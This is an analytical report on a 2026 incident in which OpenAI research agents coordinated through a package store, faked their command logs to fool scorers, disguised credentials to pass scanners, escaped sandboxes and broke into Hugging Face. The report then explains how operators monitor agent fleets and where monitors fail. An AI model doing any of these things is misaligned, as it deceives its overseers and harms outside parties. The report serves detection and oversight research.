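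R stays above 1 only if the share of agents that follow is greater than 1 divided by the number reached. If an agent can write to only two others, more than half of them have to follow. If 500 agents read its message on a shared board, slightly more than 0.2% is enough, so a board can spread an idea that most agents ignore.

On the afternoon of July 9, an agent announced a technique for falsifying the recorded results of its own commands. At least 30 agents had used such a technique by the end of the day, and at least 96 by July 13. Those 96 were only about 7% of the trajectories that Wijk and colleagues examined.

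R also falls as a deviation spreads. If half the agents that a message reaches have already joined, only the other half can still follow, so an initial R of 2 has dropped to 1. Growth on the main board slowed within hours. In the first three hours, 53 agents posted, which would correspond to a doubling about every half hour. After six hours the number was 76, an increase of less than half. Perhaps most of the agents already exploring the store had found the board by then.

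Many more agents arrived after OpenAI launched further batches on July 10 and 11. A new batch increases the number of participants even if no agent has persuaded another, so an operator cannot calculate R from that number alone. Over 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack joined in. But many of them had come there looking for a way to cheat on an impossible task, so this share may not apply to agents doing ordinary work.

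### Copying or the same idea twice

Agents on the same model often have the same idea when they face the same problem, which makes contagion hard to tell from a common cause. The inboxes on the July board show both. One agent created an inbox, but nobody left a message in it. About five hours later, a second agent set one up to escape the crowded top level. Wijk and colleagues believe the second agent had the idea independently, since it described the inbox in its reasoning as a new convention. The first clear case of copying came later that day.

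The folders look much alike, so an investigator needs the trajectories, which show what each agent had read before it acted, to tell whether an agent invented the idea or copied it. Even the agents could misjudge this. The agent that founded the main board thought that many others had discovered messaging at the same time, and apparently did not realise how far its own post had inspired them. It also did not know that other agents had opened a board earlier.

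Contagion can spread between agents that run at different times or on different models. On July 19, agents on a different internal OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator rights. The agents in AISI's tests likewise used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left on GitHub. Stopping every running agent does not end the contagion if such material remains, because later agents can still find it.

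### Coordination

In contagion, an agent may never learn that another acted on its message. Coordination requires agents to respond to each other, as some of the agents did in July when they formed teams with others that had the same task.

OpenAI believes that this behaviour began with its own training. Some models had learned to work together through the official collaboration tool and kept trying to do so in tasks where the tool was unavailable. Typically, an agent first wrote a note in a shared system, either as a memory aid or as a test. Another agent found the note, concluded that it was not alone and started to use the system to collaborate. In a made-up example that OpenAI considers typical, an agent places its answer to one test question in a web address and asks for the answer to another question.

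Agents also worked together on questions that none of them could easily settle alone. On July 9, an agent reported that its sandbox had restarted unexpectedly and asked whether others knew how to trigger a restart, which might load one of the easier programs. An early theory was that the sandboxes had run out of memory, but the group dropped it when agents soon reported restarts without heavy memory use. Another agent predicted when the next wave of restarts would come and was wrong.

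The main coordinator then put one agent in charge of the question. That agent made little progress, but after further restarts another agent built a program that posted regular signals to the board. When the signals stopped, the other agents knew exactly when the restart had happened. The trace is characteristic of coordination because the agents did different things, and much of what they did makes sense only in light of the others' work.

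More agents probably joined the attack on Hugging Face through contagion than through coordination. Wijk and colleagues classified the reasons of 100 agents, and only 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour. Most of the others seem to have joined through contagion, after reading about the opportunity, and some of them took on a particular role afterwards.

OpenAI had interrupted contagion and coordination once before, when it rebuilt the package store, which erased the first message board. It also removed the shared login and restricted the requests that agents could send. But the impossible tasks remained in ExploitGym, and the models kept the habits they had learned in training. In the new experiments, the earliest trajectory that Wijk and colleagues examined began around 21:00 on July 7, and by 17:00 the next day agents were leaving each other messages again.

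## What a laboratory can see of its agents and how complete the records are

The first messages on the new board appeared on July 8, eleven days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI's systems recorded much of what happened in between. The package store held the messages, the trajectories contained the agents' commands, and many agents had written in their chains of thought that the activity was outside their task. The activity stayed hidden because nobody was looking at these records, but a deviation can also stay hidden because no system recorded it.

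### A register of what is running

The most basic record is a list of the jobs using a model. OpenAI apparently had no complete list in July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, staff had reported by July 23 that they had shut down every job using the family of research models behind the attack. On July 29 they found one more version of the model, with little traffic, and shut that down too.

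OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central register, introduced in November, that tracks every research job that uses a model, including training runs, evaluations and data processing. Raj explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026) that each new job requests a unique number, which it must send with every request for model output. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks whether the job with that number may continue. Any job that involves agents also needs an approved safety case, a documented argument that its risks are acceptable.

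Such a register can expose a job that nobody approved, but it does not show what the agents do within an approved one. The July evaluations were routine tests, so they would presumably have kept valid numbers throughout the attack. A job number also doesn't identify an individual agent, because one evaluation can launch many. The register works only if every job passes through it. OpenAI constantly checks for models running outside the system, according to a Russian news report, The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The register is also a new point of failure. If it goes down, the engines refuse all requests and research stops.

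Tracing an action to one agent requires an identifier for each agent. Because the agents shared a login, the account name on an entry in the first package store did not identify which agent had written it. On the second board, agents chose their own names, often after their tasks, and both the founder and the first main coordinator called themselves PHASEONE, with different endings. Wijk and colleagues therefore had to attribute each message by searching the trajectories for the action that wrote it. Much of that search would have been unnecessary if the operator had issued each agent an identifier that it could not change or lend to another agent.

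### Commands, connections and accounts

An action log records each command an agent gives and the result it receives. It can expose a plain breach, such as a command that opens a forbidden file. Keeping the log takes little extra work, since the software around the model has to pass on every command anyway, but reading it takes a lot. The log leaves out whatever happens after the agent stops, such as what was done by the small programs that some July agents left behind to run during scoring.

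Network logs record which machines connect to each other and how much data they exchange. On June 27, a security tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a machine tries many network entrances to find open ones. OpenAI's responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and discovered that the agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route to other systems. Network data had led OpenAI to the first board a week before the outage, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue.

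This source reveals little when agents misuse a permitted connection. When the July agents used the package store as a relay, the traffic leaving their sandboxes went to an approved address. Refused requests can reveal more. On July 6, about 35 hours before the first success, someone or something tried three times to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store and failed. But ordinary misconfigured programs also produce refused requests, so an operator that investigates every one will spend much of its time on harmless errors.

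Account logs record logins, new users and changes to permissions, so they can reveal an agent that has acquired permissions nobody gave it. The July 19 alert came from these logs, which showed accounts belonging to the package store making unusual identity-related requests.

OpenAI's account logs could not show what agents did with other people's credentials at Hugging Face, because those logins happened on Hugging Face's systems. The two companies made the connection only when they compared their findings on July 20. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found among the agents' files, and had found the address of OpenAI's package store during its own investigation. An operator's records of its agents can therefore be incomplete even when all its logs work, and the victim may hold the missing records.

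### Host sensors, shared services and tripwires

Sensors on the host, the machine on which sandboxes run, watch from outside the sandbox for programs that gain rights they should not have or behave unusually. On July 9, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox, which is the kind of step these sensors should catch. OpenAI added more host sensors after the incident. Anthropic had started to expand its own in a security programme that began in April.

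Host sensors are less useful against agents that only talk to each other, because agents can do so by creating a folder in a package store, which requires no special rights. The sensors also have to run on every machine and be tuned so that ordinary maintenance does not set them off. An agent that takes over the host may be able to interfere with its sensors, so the operator should store their readings outside the host.

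The logs and contents of a shared service show contact between agents more directly than any other record. When OpenAI took the compromised package store offline in July, it preserved the old storage. It later dated the first file an agent wrote there to April 20, about three weeks before the first message. At the time, nobody would have had an obvious reason to look for messages in a package store.

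The second board was easy to notice. When OpenAI copied that part of the store for Wijk and colleagues on July 20, it contained about 20 million files and folders. Only about 63,000 of these, or roughly one in 300, were individual messages, but most of the others also seemed to be related to cheating on cyber tasks. A reviewer who opened almost any of them would have had a reason to look further.

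A tripwire is a decoy, such as a fake password or file, that no legitimate task requires. Any use of it is suspicious, so it can keep false alarms low without anyone having to interpret an agent's intentions. OpenAI is adding tripwires to its research systems, along with automated programs that regularly test whether its controls work. The July agents searched widely for credentials and might well have picked up a decoy. But an agent that only posts requests for help would never touch one, so an untouched tripwire is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

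### The chain of thought

The other sources show what agents do, but the chain of thought can also show why, sometimes before an agent has done anything. The July agents wrote openly about deceiving the scorer. At least 20% of the agents Wijk and colleagues studied expressed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions but showed little interest in changing their recorded reasoning, possibly because they wanted to fool an automated scorer. In the cases the researchers saw, no agent gave deceiving humans as its reason for tampering.

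An operator cannot rely on this openness. A model may act on considerations that it does not write down, and training can make the problem worse. If a grader scores the chain of thought, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well but no longer reflects what it is doing. In spring 2026, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its runs because several settings were wrong, and it added technical barriers to prevent this. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes a passage from OpenAI reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

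Reading so much text requires another model, which needs its own computing power. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August for its riskiest work adds about 20% to the computing power that work uses. Monitoring therefore takes about a sixth of the combined total (20 units of every 120), and a smaller share of the whole cluster if some of the work has no monitor. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* overstates the share by equating it with a fifth of a computing cluster.

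### Why a monitor has to read the whole run

Many safety controls judge one action at a time. They block an action that is forbidden and ask the user to approve one that is sensitive. This can work for an assistant that takes a few steps and stops, but a persistent agent gets many chances to find a gap. Suppose a filter stops 99% of forbidden attempts, and an agent that has been refused keeps trying in new ways. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is

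1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

Someone who saw only the successful attempt would not know about the refusals before it. For example, an OpenAI agent disguised a login credential to get it past a scanner, and the earlier block explains why. The agent also said, to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to circumvent the scanner.

OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs. An agent might therefore break a limit the user set hours earlier by taking an action that would be acceptable in most other tasks. A reviewer who sees the action without the original instruction cannot recognise the breach.

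The monitor that OpenAI described in July 2026 checks an agent's trajectory, as it grows, for signs that the agent is getting around a user's restriction or a security boundary. When it finds one, it can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what the agent has done and can let it continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see where the monitor had intervened.

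When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before. In one of the low-severity cases they missed, an agent found that a resource had disappeared and logged into other machines belonging to its user. It then tried, without a good reason, to enter other employees' machines. Those attempts failed, so the mild outcome was partly due to the access controls.

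The test supports the claim that the monitor was an improvement but does not show how good it is. OpenAI did not report the number of situations or the monitor's recall. It also acknowledges that an agent does not always repeat its earlier behaviour in a replay, partly because models act with some randomness and partly because the reconstructed environment is imperfect. A replay without an alert can therefore mean that the monitor missed something or that the agent behaved well this time. OpenAI had also retrained the model to follow instructions better, and it does not say whether the replays used the retrained version.

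All the situations came from known failures, so the test could not measure how the monitor handles a new kind of deviation. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and was still working to reduce unnecessary interruptions, but it published no false-alarm rate.

The design also requires each session to have a user who can respond to an alert, such as an employee who has given an agent a programming job. An evaluation with thousands of agents doesn't have a user for each session, so the alert has to go to someone responsible for the whole experiment.

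### How far monitoring extended by late 2026

OpenAI published its account of the trajectory monitor on July 20, the same day it linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. The company had monitored chains of thought for some time, but mainly when employees used its best models for coding, and less during training and evaluation.

By late August, OpenAI had extended this monitoring to reinforcement learning and evaluations of its frontier models, aiming to cover every job in which a model has tools. The monitors check the available reasoning, the actions and the order of those actions for behaviour such as cheating, deception, data theft and attempts to get past security controls. Serious alerts go to staff on call day and night.

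OpenAI claims that this system, had it been running in July, would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, because the agents described their plans openly and had been using the board for more than two days by then. But OpenAI made the claim after the event, and it says the investigation had improved its ability to find the types of behaviour involved. A monitor adjusted to recognise one incident may do much worse on the next. In another retrospective test, OpenAI applied the automatic reviewer from its coding product to a set of trajectories from the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

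A harder test came in September, when a model in training used DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to contact an outside chatbot. According to The Insider, the company credits its training monitor with discovering this. The monitor caught a new deviation during a live run, but one success doesn't show how many other deviations it missed.

By the end of October, the system had several levels. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model that acts as a reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. An activation probe is a small program that looks for patterns in the numbers a model computes internally, so it can detect signals that do not appear in the model's written output. Such a system typically applies the fastest check to everything and reserves the slower ones for suspicious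 cases. This saves computing power, but a case that the first check passes may never reach the others.

OpenAI tests the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. The audits are the most important of these checks for estimating recall, because they can cover activity that raised no alert.

A case that OpenAI disclosed on November 18 shows why the monitor needs to see what an agent writes as well as what it carries out. The incident had occurred a few weeks earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. After its context (the text a model has in view as it works) was reset, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran the scripts and sent no email, so a network log would have contained no sign of the plan. OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that the behaviour came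 from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

Anthropic had a similar gap. It monitored its internal coding agents and watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most evaluations it ran automated reviews on only a sample of trajectories after the runs had ended. Anthropic says its earlier security work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. This helps explain why a January break-in went unnoticed until a search in the summer.

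In August, Anthropic added a classifier that monitors evaluations for agents that probe their surroundings aggressively, try to escape, or unexpectedly obtain internet access. When it detects an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking an action in advance can prevent harm, whereas a monitor that reads the action afterwards can at best limit what follows. But the classifier has to decide quickly, and each false alarm ends a run.

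Anthropic also ran automated monitors over the records of recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox to reach outside resources. Models had exploited various configuration errors, but none of these led to a compromise of systems beyond the sandbox.

Anthropic had to modify the classifier for use in training, because penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it can teach the model to behave in ways the monitor misses rather than to behave safely. By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning, but it kept some high-risk training environments closed until people could review them and others until an improved classifier was ready.

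It also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. Outside companies that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now continuously monitor the agents' reasoning, actions and network activity, using a monitor whose instructions state what the exercise permits. In the misconfigured tests, a monitor without those instructions could have classified an attack on a real company as part of the assignment.

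By November, both companies had automated monitoring in the areas where their agents had caused the summer's incidents. Neither had shown through independent measurements what share of deviations its monitoring catches. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has also published no independent test results for its register, and no figures on how often false alerts have led the company to stop a job.

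### How much investigators could recover

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues is one of the few to measure how complete such records are. OpenAI first invited them for two days, then let them return twice, for six days in total, because the first sets of data had limitations. At first they had about 285 trajectories, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Later they received a larger set, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main board.

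| Record | What the investigators had | What was missing or altered |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | About 1.2 million entries from the main board | Up to 5% of the unauthorised communication in the package store, and an apparently small amount on outside services |
| Trajectories | About 1,300 | A little under 10% of the agents' activity on the board |
| Results of commands | The results recorded in the trajectories | False results in places in about 7% of trajectories |
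| Times | The approximate start and end of each trajectory | The times of individual actions, which the investigators had to reconstruct |

Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files and not separate messages.

To estimate how much of the activity their records covered, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. This suggested that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of activity on the board between July 7 and 13. But most of the trajectories lacked a small part of the agent's work, often because a sandbox had restarted, and some broke off early. After allowing for these gaps, they estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the activity.

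That is a high figure for an incident of this size, but it covers only agents that used the board. The researchers selected agents on that basis, so one that deviated alone or through another channel would usually be missing from the collection. The figure also reflects what OpenAI could assemble weeks later with many people searching, rather than what anyone could see on July 11. Without the times of individual actions, it would have been hard even to establish which of two agents acted first.

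False results are a different problem from missing ones because a reader may not notice them. Agents had developed a way to make the record show one command while a different one ran. In a simple test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have returned "REAL", but the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST". All the changes the researchers found were small, obvious experiments. A more careful forgery would have been harder to find, so the true share could be higher than 7%.

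OpenAI's technical report states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is difficult to reconcile with the false results in the trajectories that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI may mean that agents did not manage to edit stored logs afterwards, which would agree with what Wijk and colleagues found. In either case, the agent had to prepare the forgery through actions that an investigator can still see in the trajectory, along with its reasoning about the plan. An investigator could also find commands missing from the trajectory by comparing it with a network or host log, which the agent's tools do not write.

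Even a complete set of records would have been too long for people to read. Many of the trajectories ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. A token is roughly three quarters of a word, so a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens. Reading 1,300 trajectories of that length would take about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

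Wijk and colleagues therefore relied on AI agents to read the trajectories, which cost about $400,000 in model use, or roughly $300 per trajectory. These analysts produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. They made errors that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose trajectory they were reading, which could make the July agents appear more honest or better coordinated than they were. The researchers also could not rule out that the analysts, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, had misled them. The researchers checked what they could by hand and believe that a careful human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

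The researchers' independence was also limited. They took no payment, but OpenAI did not charge them for using models. They could request data but could not retrieve it directly from OpenAI's systems, and they had no access to the research model. OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public. Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in passages they marked. One of those passages concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the research model, information that would have helped readers judge where the behaviour came from.

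Longer assessments are now under way. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine both alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research, another of the firms, will test whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to work secretly against its developers. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* says that Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to let outside evaluators see what an employee can see. Thezvi welcomes the choice of firms but objects that their access falls short of that promise.

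## Detecting that many agents are deviating together

A monitor that reads one agent's trajectory at a time can be accurate and still raise mostly false alerts, because real deviations are rare. Suppose a laboratory runs 30,000 agents and a monitor reviews each one every hour, which makes 720,000 reviews a day. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the monitor raises about 720 false alerts a day. If one review in 100,000 contains a real deviation, a monitor with 90% recall flags about 6.5 of the 7.2 real cases each day, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are real.

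The share of alerts that are real is called precision:

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the share of reviews that contain a real deviation, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate. In this example, perfect recall would add less than one real alert a day. To make half the alerts real, the operator would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about one in 110,000, which is more than a hundred times lower.

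These rates are assumptions, but the same problem appears in experiments. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a detector for silent failures, in which an agent leaves its task unfinished without reporting an error. They set it to flag 10% of successful runs. A quarter of its alerts are correct if 5% of runs fail, but only 6% are correct if 1% fail. Both figures imply that the detector catches about 63% of silent failures. If one run in 100,000 failed, it would raise about 16,000 false alerts for each correct one.

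Reviewing agents separately can also miss harm that no single trajectory shows. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes an agent that splits a harmful request into harmless-looking parts and gives each to a different agent, so a monitor has to read the trajectories together. The paper recommends watching the agent that assigns the work, because its trajectory contains every request. This would have been less useful in July because no single agent assigned most of the work, but nearly all the messages were on the board.

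In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the first message board and some forbidden internet access. The breach's importance depended on how many other agents were using the same board. It might have seemed minor if only one agent was involved, and nobody could tell from a single trajectory whether there were others.

### Counting agents that do the same unusual thing

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) adapts methods that regulators use against price-fixing. It distinguishes monitoring behaviour, such as prices or resource use, from monitoring communication, such as messages and shared memory. Counting is the simplest way to monitor behaviour across a fleet of agents.

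The operator chooses an event that is rare in normal work, such as an agent accessing a storage location that no approved job has registered. It ignores details that vary between agents, such as file names, so that equivalent actions count as the same event. It then counts how many different agents triggered the event over a fixed period, because one busy agent can trigger it thousands of times. Finally, it compares this count with the number it would normally expect.

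If agents act independently and the event is rare, the count roughly follows a Poisson distribution. When the operator expects λ agents, the probability of seeing at least k is

P(X ≥ k) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) × λ^i / i!, summed from i = 0 to i = k − 1.

Suppose two agents an hour normally access an unregistered location, so the operator expects eight in four hours. The probability of seeing 50 or more in that time by chance is about 2 × 10^(−23).

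The baseline of two agents an hour is invented for this example. On the main July board, 53 agents posted within three hours, which would be far above that baseline. But if 20 agents an hour normally touched such locations, the operator would expect 80 in four hours, and 50 would look low. A narrower event, such as several agents writing in a folder that one of them created, would probably have a much lower baseline and make the board easier to notice.

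A real operator would watch many locations at once, which increases the number of false alerts. If eight agents are expected, a count of 20 or more occurs by chance about once in 4,000 periods. That is one false alert every 22 months for a single location, but about 15 a day across 10,000 locations with the same baseline. Raising the threshold to 30 agents reduces the total across all the locations to about one in 20 years, and the July board would still have exceeded it.

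Counting can also make weak alerts more useful. The monitor in the first example raises about 30 false alerts an hour. If these fall evenly into 100 categories, the operator expects 0.3 per category each hour, and ten in the same category would occur by chance about once in 800 billion cases. The operator can take those ten seriously even though fewer than 1% of individual alerts are real. However, false alerts can also cluster, because a monitor that misclassifies a new type of harmless task will raise the same false alert for every agent that has the task.

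New jobs cause a similar problem. Suppose a laboratory launches a large batch of agents in one of every 100 four-hour periods, and the expected count rises from 8 to 80 during that period. The operator would then see 50 or more agents about every 17 days without any deviation. It can correct for part of this by basing the expected count on the size of the fleet:

λ = normal events per agent-hour × number of agents × hours.

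New agents may also explore more than agents that are well into their tasks, so the operator should compare them with earlier batches at the same stage. But this correction can hide a real joint deviation, such as the one among agents on the July board, many of which came from newly launched batches.

### Adding up small increases

A count over a few hours is good at catching sudden outbreaks but can miss a small, lasting increase. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a test that carries each hour's excess forward:

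S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k).

Here x_t is the number of agents that produce the event for the first time in hour t, and k is an allowance set between the normal rate and the rate the operator wants to detect. The sum starts at zero and never falls below it. The operator raises an alert when the sum reaches a threshold, h. With an allowance of three, hourly counts of 2, 5, 4, 3 and 6 give sums of 0, 2, 3, 3 and 6.

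Suppose the true rate doubles from two deviating agents an hour to four. The average count in four hours is then 16, and a count of 30 or more occurs only about once in 880 periods, so a test with a threshold of 30 would take almost five months on average to raise an alert. A CUSUM with an allowance of three an hour and a threshold of 30 would grow by about one an hour and raise an alert after about 30 hours.

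The method achieves this speed without accepting more false alerts. At the normal rate of two an hour, the probability that a chance increase starting in any given hour ever reaches the threshold h is at most e^(−0.763h). With h = 30, there would be less than one false alert in eight billion hours for one location, or less than one in 90 years across 10,000 locations. Like the Poisson calculation, this bound holds only if the agents act independently and the normal rate is stable.

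A slow deviation can still go undetected if the operator keeps updating its baseline. Suppose 48 agents a day use a hidden channel and the number grows by 5% a day. The next day's count is about 50, an increase of two, which is well within the normal random variation of about seven. An operator that compares each day with the one before may see nothing unusual, but after 60 days nearly 900 agents a day are using the channel.

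The solution is to take the baseline from an earlier period that someone has checked. At OpenAI, agents had been leaving messages in the package store since May 12, so a baseline from June would have counted these messages as normal. But a fixed baseline goes out of date as the laboratory's work changes, and the operator has to repeat the check before replacing it.

The operator also has to choose the right event to count. In the training run that OpenAI reviewed, a CUSUM of serious unauthorised communication could have detected a rise that a CUSUM of the total would have missed.

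### Mapping who writes and who reads

An operator can use the logs of a shared service to build a graph of the contacts between agents. For each file or message, the operator draws an arrow from the agent that wrote it to each agent that read it. The operator leaves out approved software packages, because almost every agent reads them and they would connect the whole fleet. A fleet of 30,000 agents has about 900 million possible arrows, but the operator has to store only those that appear in the logs.

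It then looks for large connected groups, for writers with many readers, and for pairs of agents that have read each other's messages. The share of linked pairs with contact in both directions is called reciprocity:

reciprocity = pairs with arrows in both directions / pairs with at least one arrow.

For example, if three agents read a message from agent A, and A reads a reply from one of them, one of the three linked pairs is two-way, so reciprocity is one third. Links that are mostly one-way suggest contagion, while many two-way links suggest coordination.

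According to Wijk and colleagues, about 25,000 messages on the July board, or two in five, named a recipient. These names can help an operator trace messages between agents when it has no record of who read them, but they are less reliable than read logs because the July agents could post under any name.

*SentinelAgent* (2025) presents a system that looks for anomalies in single agents, in interactions between two agents, and in longer chains of interactions. Chains matter because information can pass through several harmless-looking interactions before an agent misuses it. The system also includes an overseeing agent that can intervene.

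Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a graph detector called XG-Guard on teams in which attackers had given some agents malicious instructions, misused their tools or planted false memories. XG-Guard converts each agent's messages into numbers that represent their meaning, combines them with information from the agents it communicates with, and calculates an average for the conversation. The further an agent is from this average, the more suspicious XG-Guard rates it. The detector learned only from normal conversations, so it needed no labelled examples of attacks.

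The researchers measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Across six datasets and four team structures, XG-Guard had an AUROC between 0.87 and nearly 1, while BlindGuard, an earlier detector that also used no labelled attacks, had one between 0.56 and 0.94. G-Safeguard, which had learned from labelled attacks, had an AUROC of at least 0.95.

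XG-Guard works only if most agents behave normally. Suppose normal behaviour has a value of 0 and an attack has a value of 1. If 10% of agents attack, the average is 0.1, and the attackers are much further from it than the others. If 90% attack, the average is 0.9, and the agents behaving normally look suspicious. Nearly all the agents active on the July board during the attack took part in it, so comparing them only with each other would have singled out the wrong agents. Comparing them with the whole fleet would have avoided this error, because most agents never used the board.

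In the experiments, XG-Guard flagged the three most suspicious agents each time. Flagging a fixed number suits a small team with a few attackers, but an operator cannot use it to tell whether three agents are deviating or three hundred.

A graph of contacts does not reveal that agents are deviating together when they do so because of a common cause. It would have had no arrows between the four agents that broke into the same company in Anthropic's misconfigured tests. An operator can find such cases by comparing what the agents did.

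### Grouping similar trajectories

To group trajectories, the operator can list each agent's unusual actions and compare the lists:

similarity = unusual actions that both agents took / unusual actions that either agent took.

If one agent took five unusual actions and another took four, with three in common, they took six different actions in total and their similarity is 3/6, or 0.5. The operator groups trajectories whose similarity is above a chosen threshold. The operator then looks for groups that have grown since an earlier period and reads a few trajectories from each.

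The next step is to find out what the members of a group have in common, such as a task, a model version or a service. In July, grouping agents by task would have drawn attention to the unsolved ExploitGym tasks without anyone having to understand the messages.

Another method is to convert the text of each trajectory into numbers and group trajectories whose numbers are close. Irrelevant changes in the text can affect the results. In the study by Naagarajan and Streif, agents served customers played by another language model. A detector based on text similarity scored 0.81 with one customer model but only 0.55 with another, although the agent model was the same. A detector based on the agent model's internal activity scored about 0.8 with both. An operator that makes a similar change could therefore weaken a text-based detector without noticing.

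Automated categories can also be too crude to show what agents are trying to do. Wijk and colleagues found that their classifier was particularly unreliable at separating direct attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so they merged the two categories. An early warning may only need to show that many agents are doing something similar, since a person can then read examples to find out what it is.

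Grouping agents by behaviour works poorly when they divide the work between them. In July, recruiters, volunteers and the agents that built tools behaved differently, although they were part of the same project. A graph of their messages would have linked them. An operator needs to compare both contacts and behaviour, since one method can detect cases that the other misses.

### How detectors perform in experiments

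Naagarajan and Streif compared several ways to detect silent failures. Their agents handled requests from simulated airline and retail customers, and a run counted as a success if the database ended in the correct state. Only 64 of 660 runs succeeded.

Their own detector reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, just before each action. It calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each number across successful runs. The score of step t is

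z_t = ‖(h_t − μ) / σ‖ / √d,

where h_t is the list of activations at that step and d is the number of values in it. The vertical bars stand for the length of the list as a vector, so the score shows how far the step is from normal. A run receives the score of its most unusual step.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Internal activations | 0.79 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Repeated cycles of actions | 0.67 |
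| Length of the transcript | 0.64 |
| Graph patterns that are rare in successful runs | 0.62 |
| Similarity of the text to successful runs | 0.55 |
| A language model as judge | 0.43 |

Counting the steps in a run detected failures better than the graph detector or the language model, even though a step count ignores what the agent did. Failing runs often had more steps, so a detector can score well just by measuring length. The language model classified 99% of runs as failures, and its confidence in each classification separated failures from successes no better than chance. An operator should compare any complex monitor with a simple step count before relying on it.

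The activation-based detector scored best, but it was less effective when there were few outward signs of trouble, with an AUROC of 0.62 on runs without tool errors. The experiment covered agents that gave up, whereas the July agents persisted far beyond their instructions. Naagarajan and Streif note that detecting harmful actions and coordination errors may require other signals, and that each deployment needs its own calibration.

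*Beyond the Transcript* (2026) studies simulated auctions in which some bidding agents deliberately coordinated in secret. They sometimes exchanged internal model states instead of text, so a monitor that read only their messages could miss the coordination. The researchers' detector looked for unusual internal states and estimated how much a private message changed the recipient's bids. Its mean AUROC was 0.99 when all bidders ran on the same model, but fell to 0.85 when they ran on different models.

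The detector still reached at least 0.92 in auctions with up to 100 bidders that ran on the same model. With 100 bidders, checking every planned exchange within the secret group required checking at most 0.2% of all possible pairs, or about 20 of 9,900. But an operator that does not know who belongs to the group would have to check many more. The bids in an auction also provide a clear measure of influence, whereas an agent that repairs software can respond to a message in many different ways.

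### Tracing a joint deviation to its source

After detecting a deviation, the operator has to find where it began. Most experiments on this problem use small teams of agents that are supposed to cooperate. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents 184 failures collected from 127 such teams. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total identifying the agent and the step responsible for each failure. The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success.

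They then tested whether language models could identify the same errors. The models read the whole log at once, read it step by step, or repeatedly narrowed it to the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The best method for finding the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, but the best method for finding the exact step was right only 14.2% of the time.

More complete records improve these results. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 220 failures that includes the instructions and messages each agent received as well as its output. The standard method found the responsible agent in 65.9% of cases and the responsible step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and information about the system, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. When the method could also rerun the system from a suspected step, it found the right step in 33.3% of cases.

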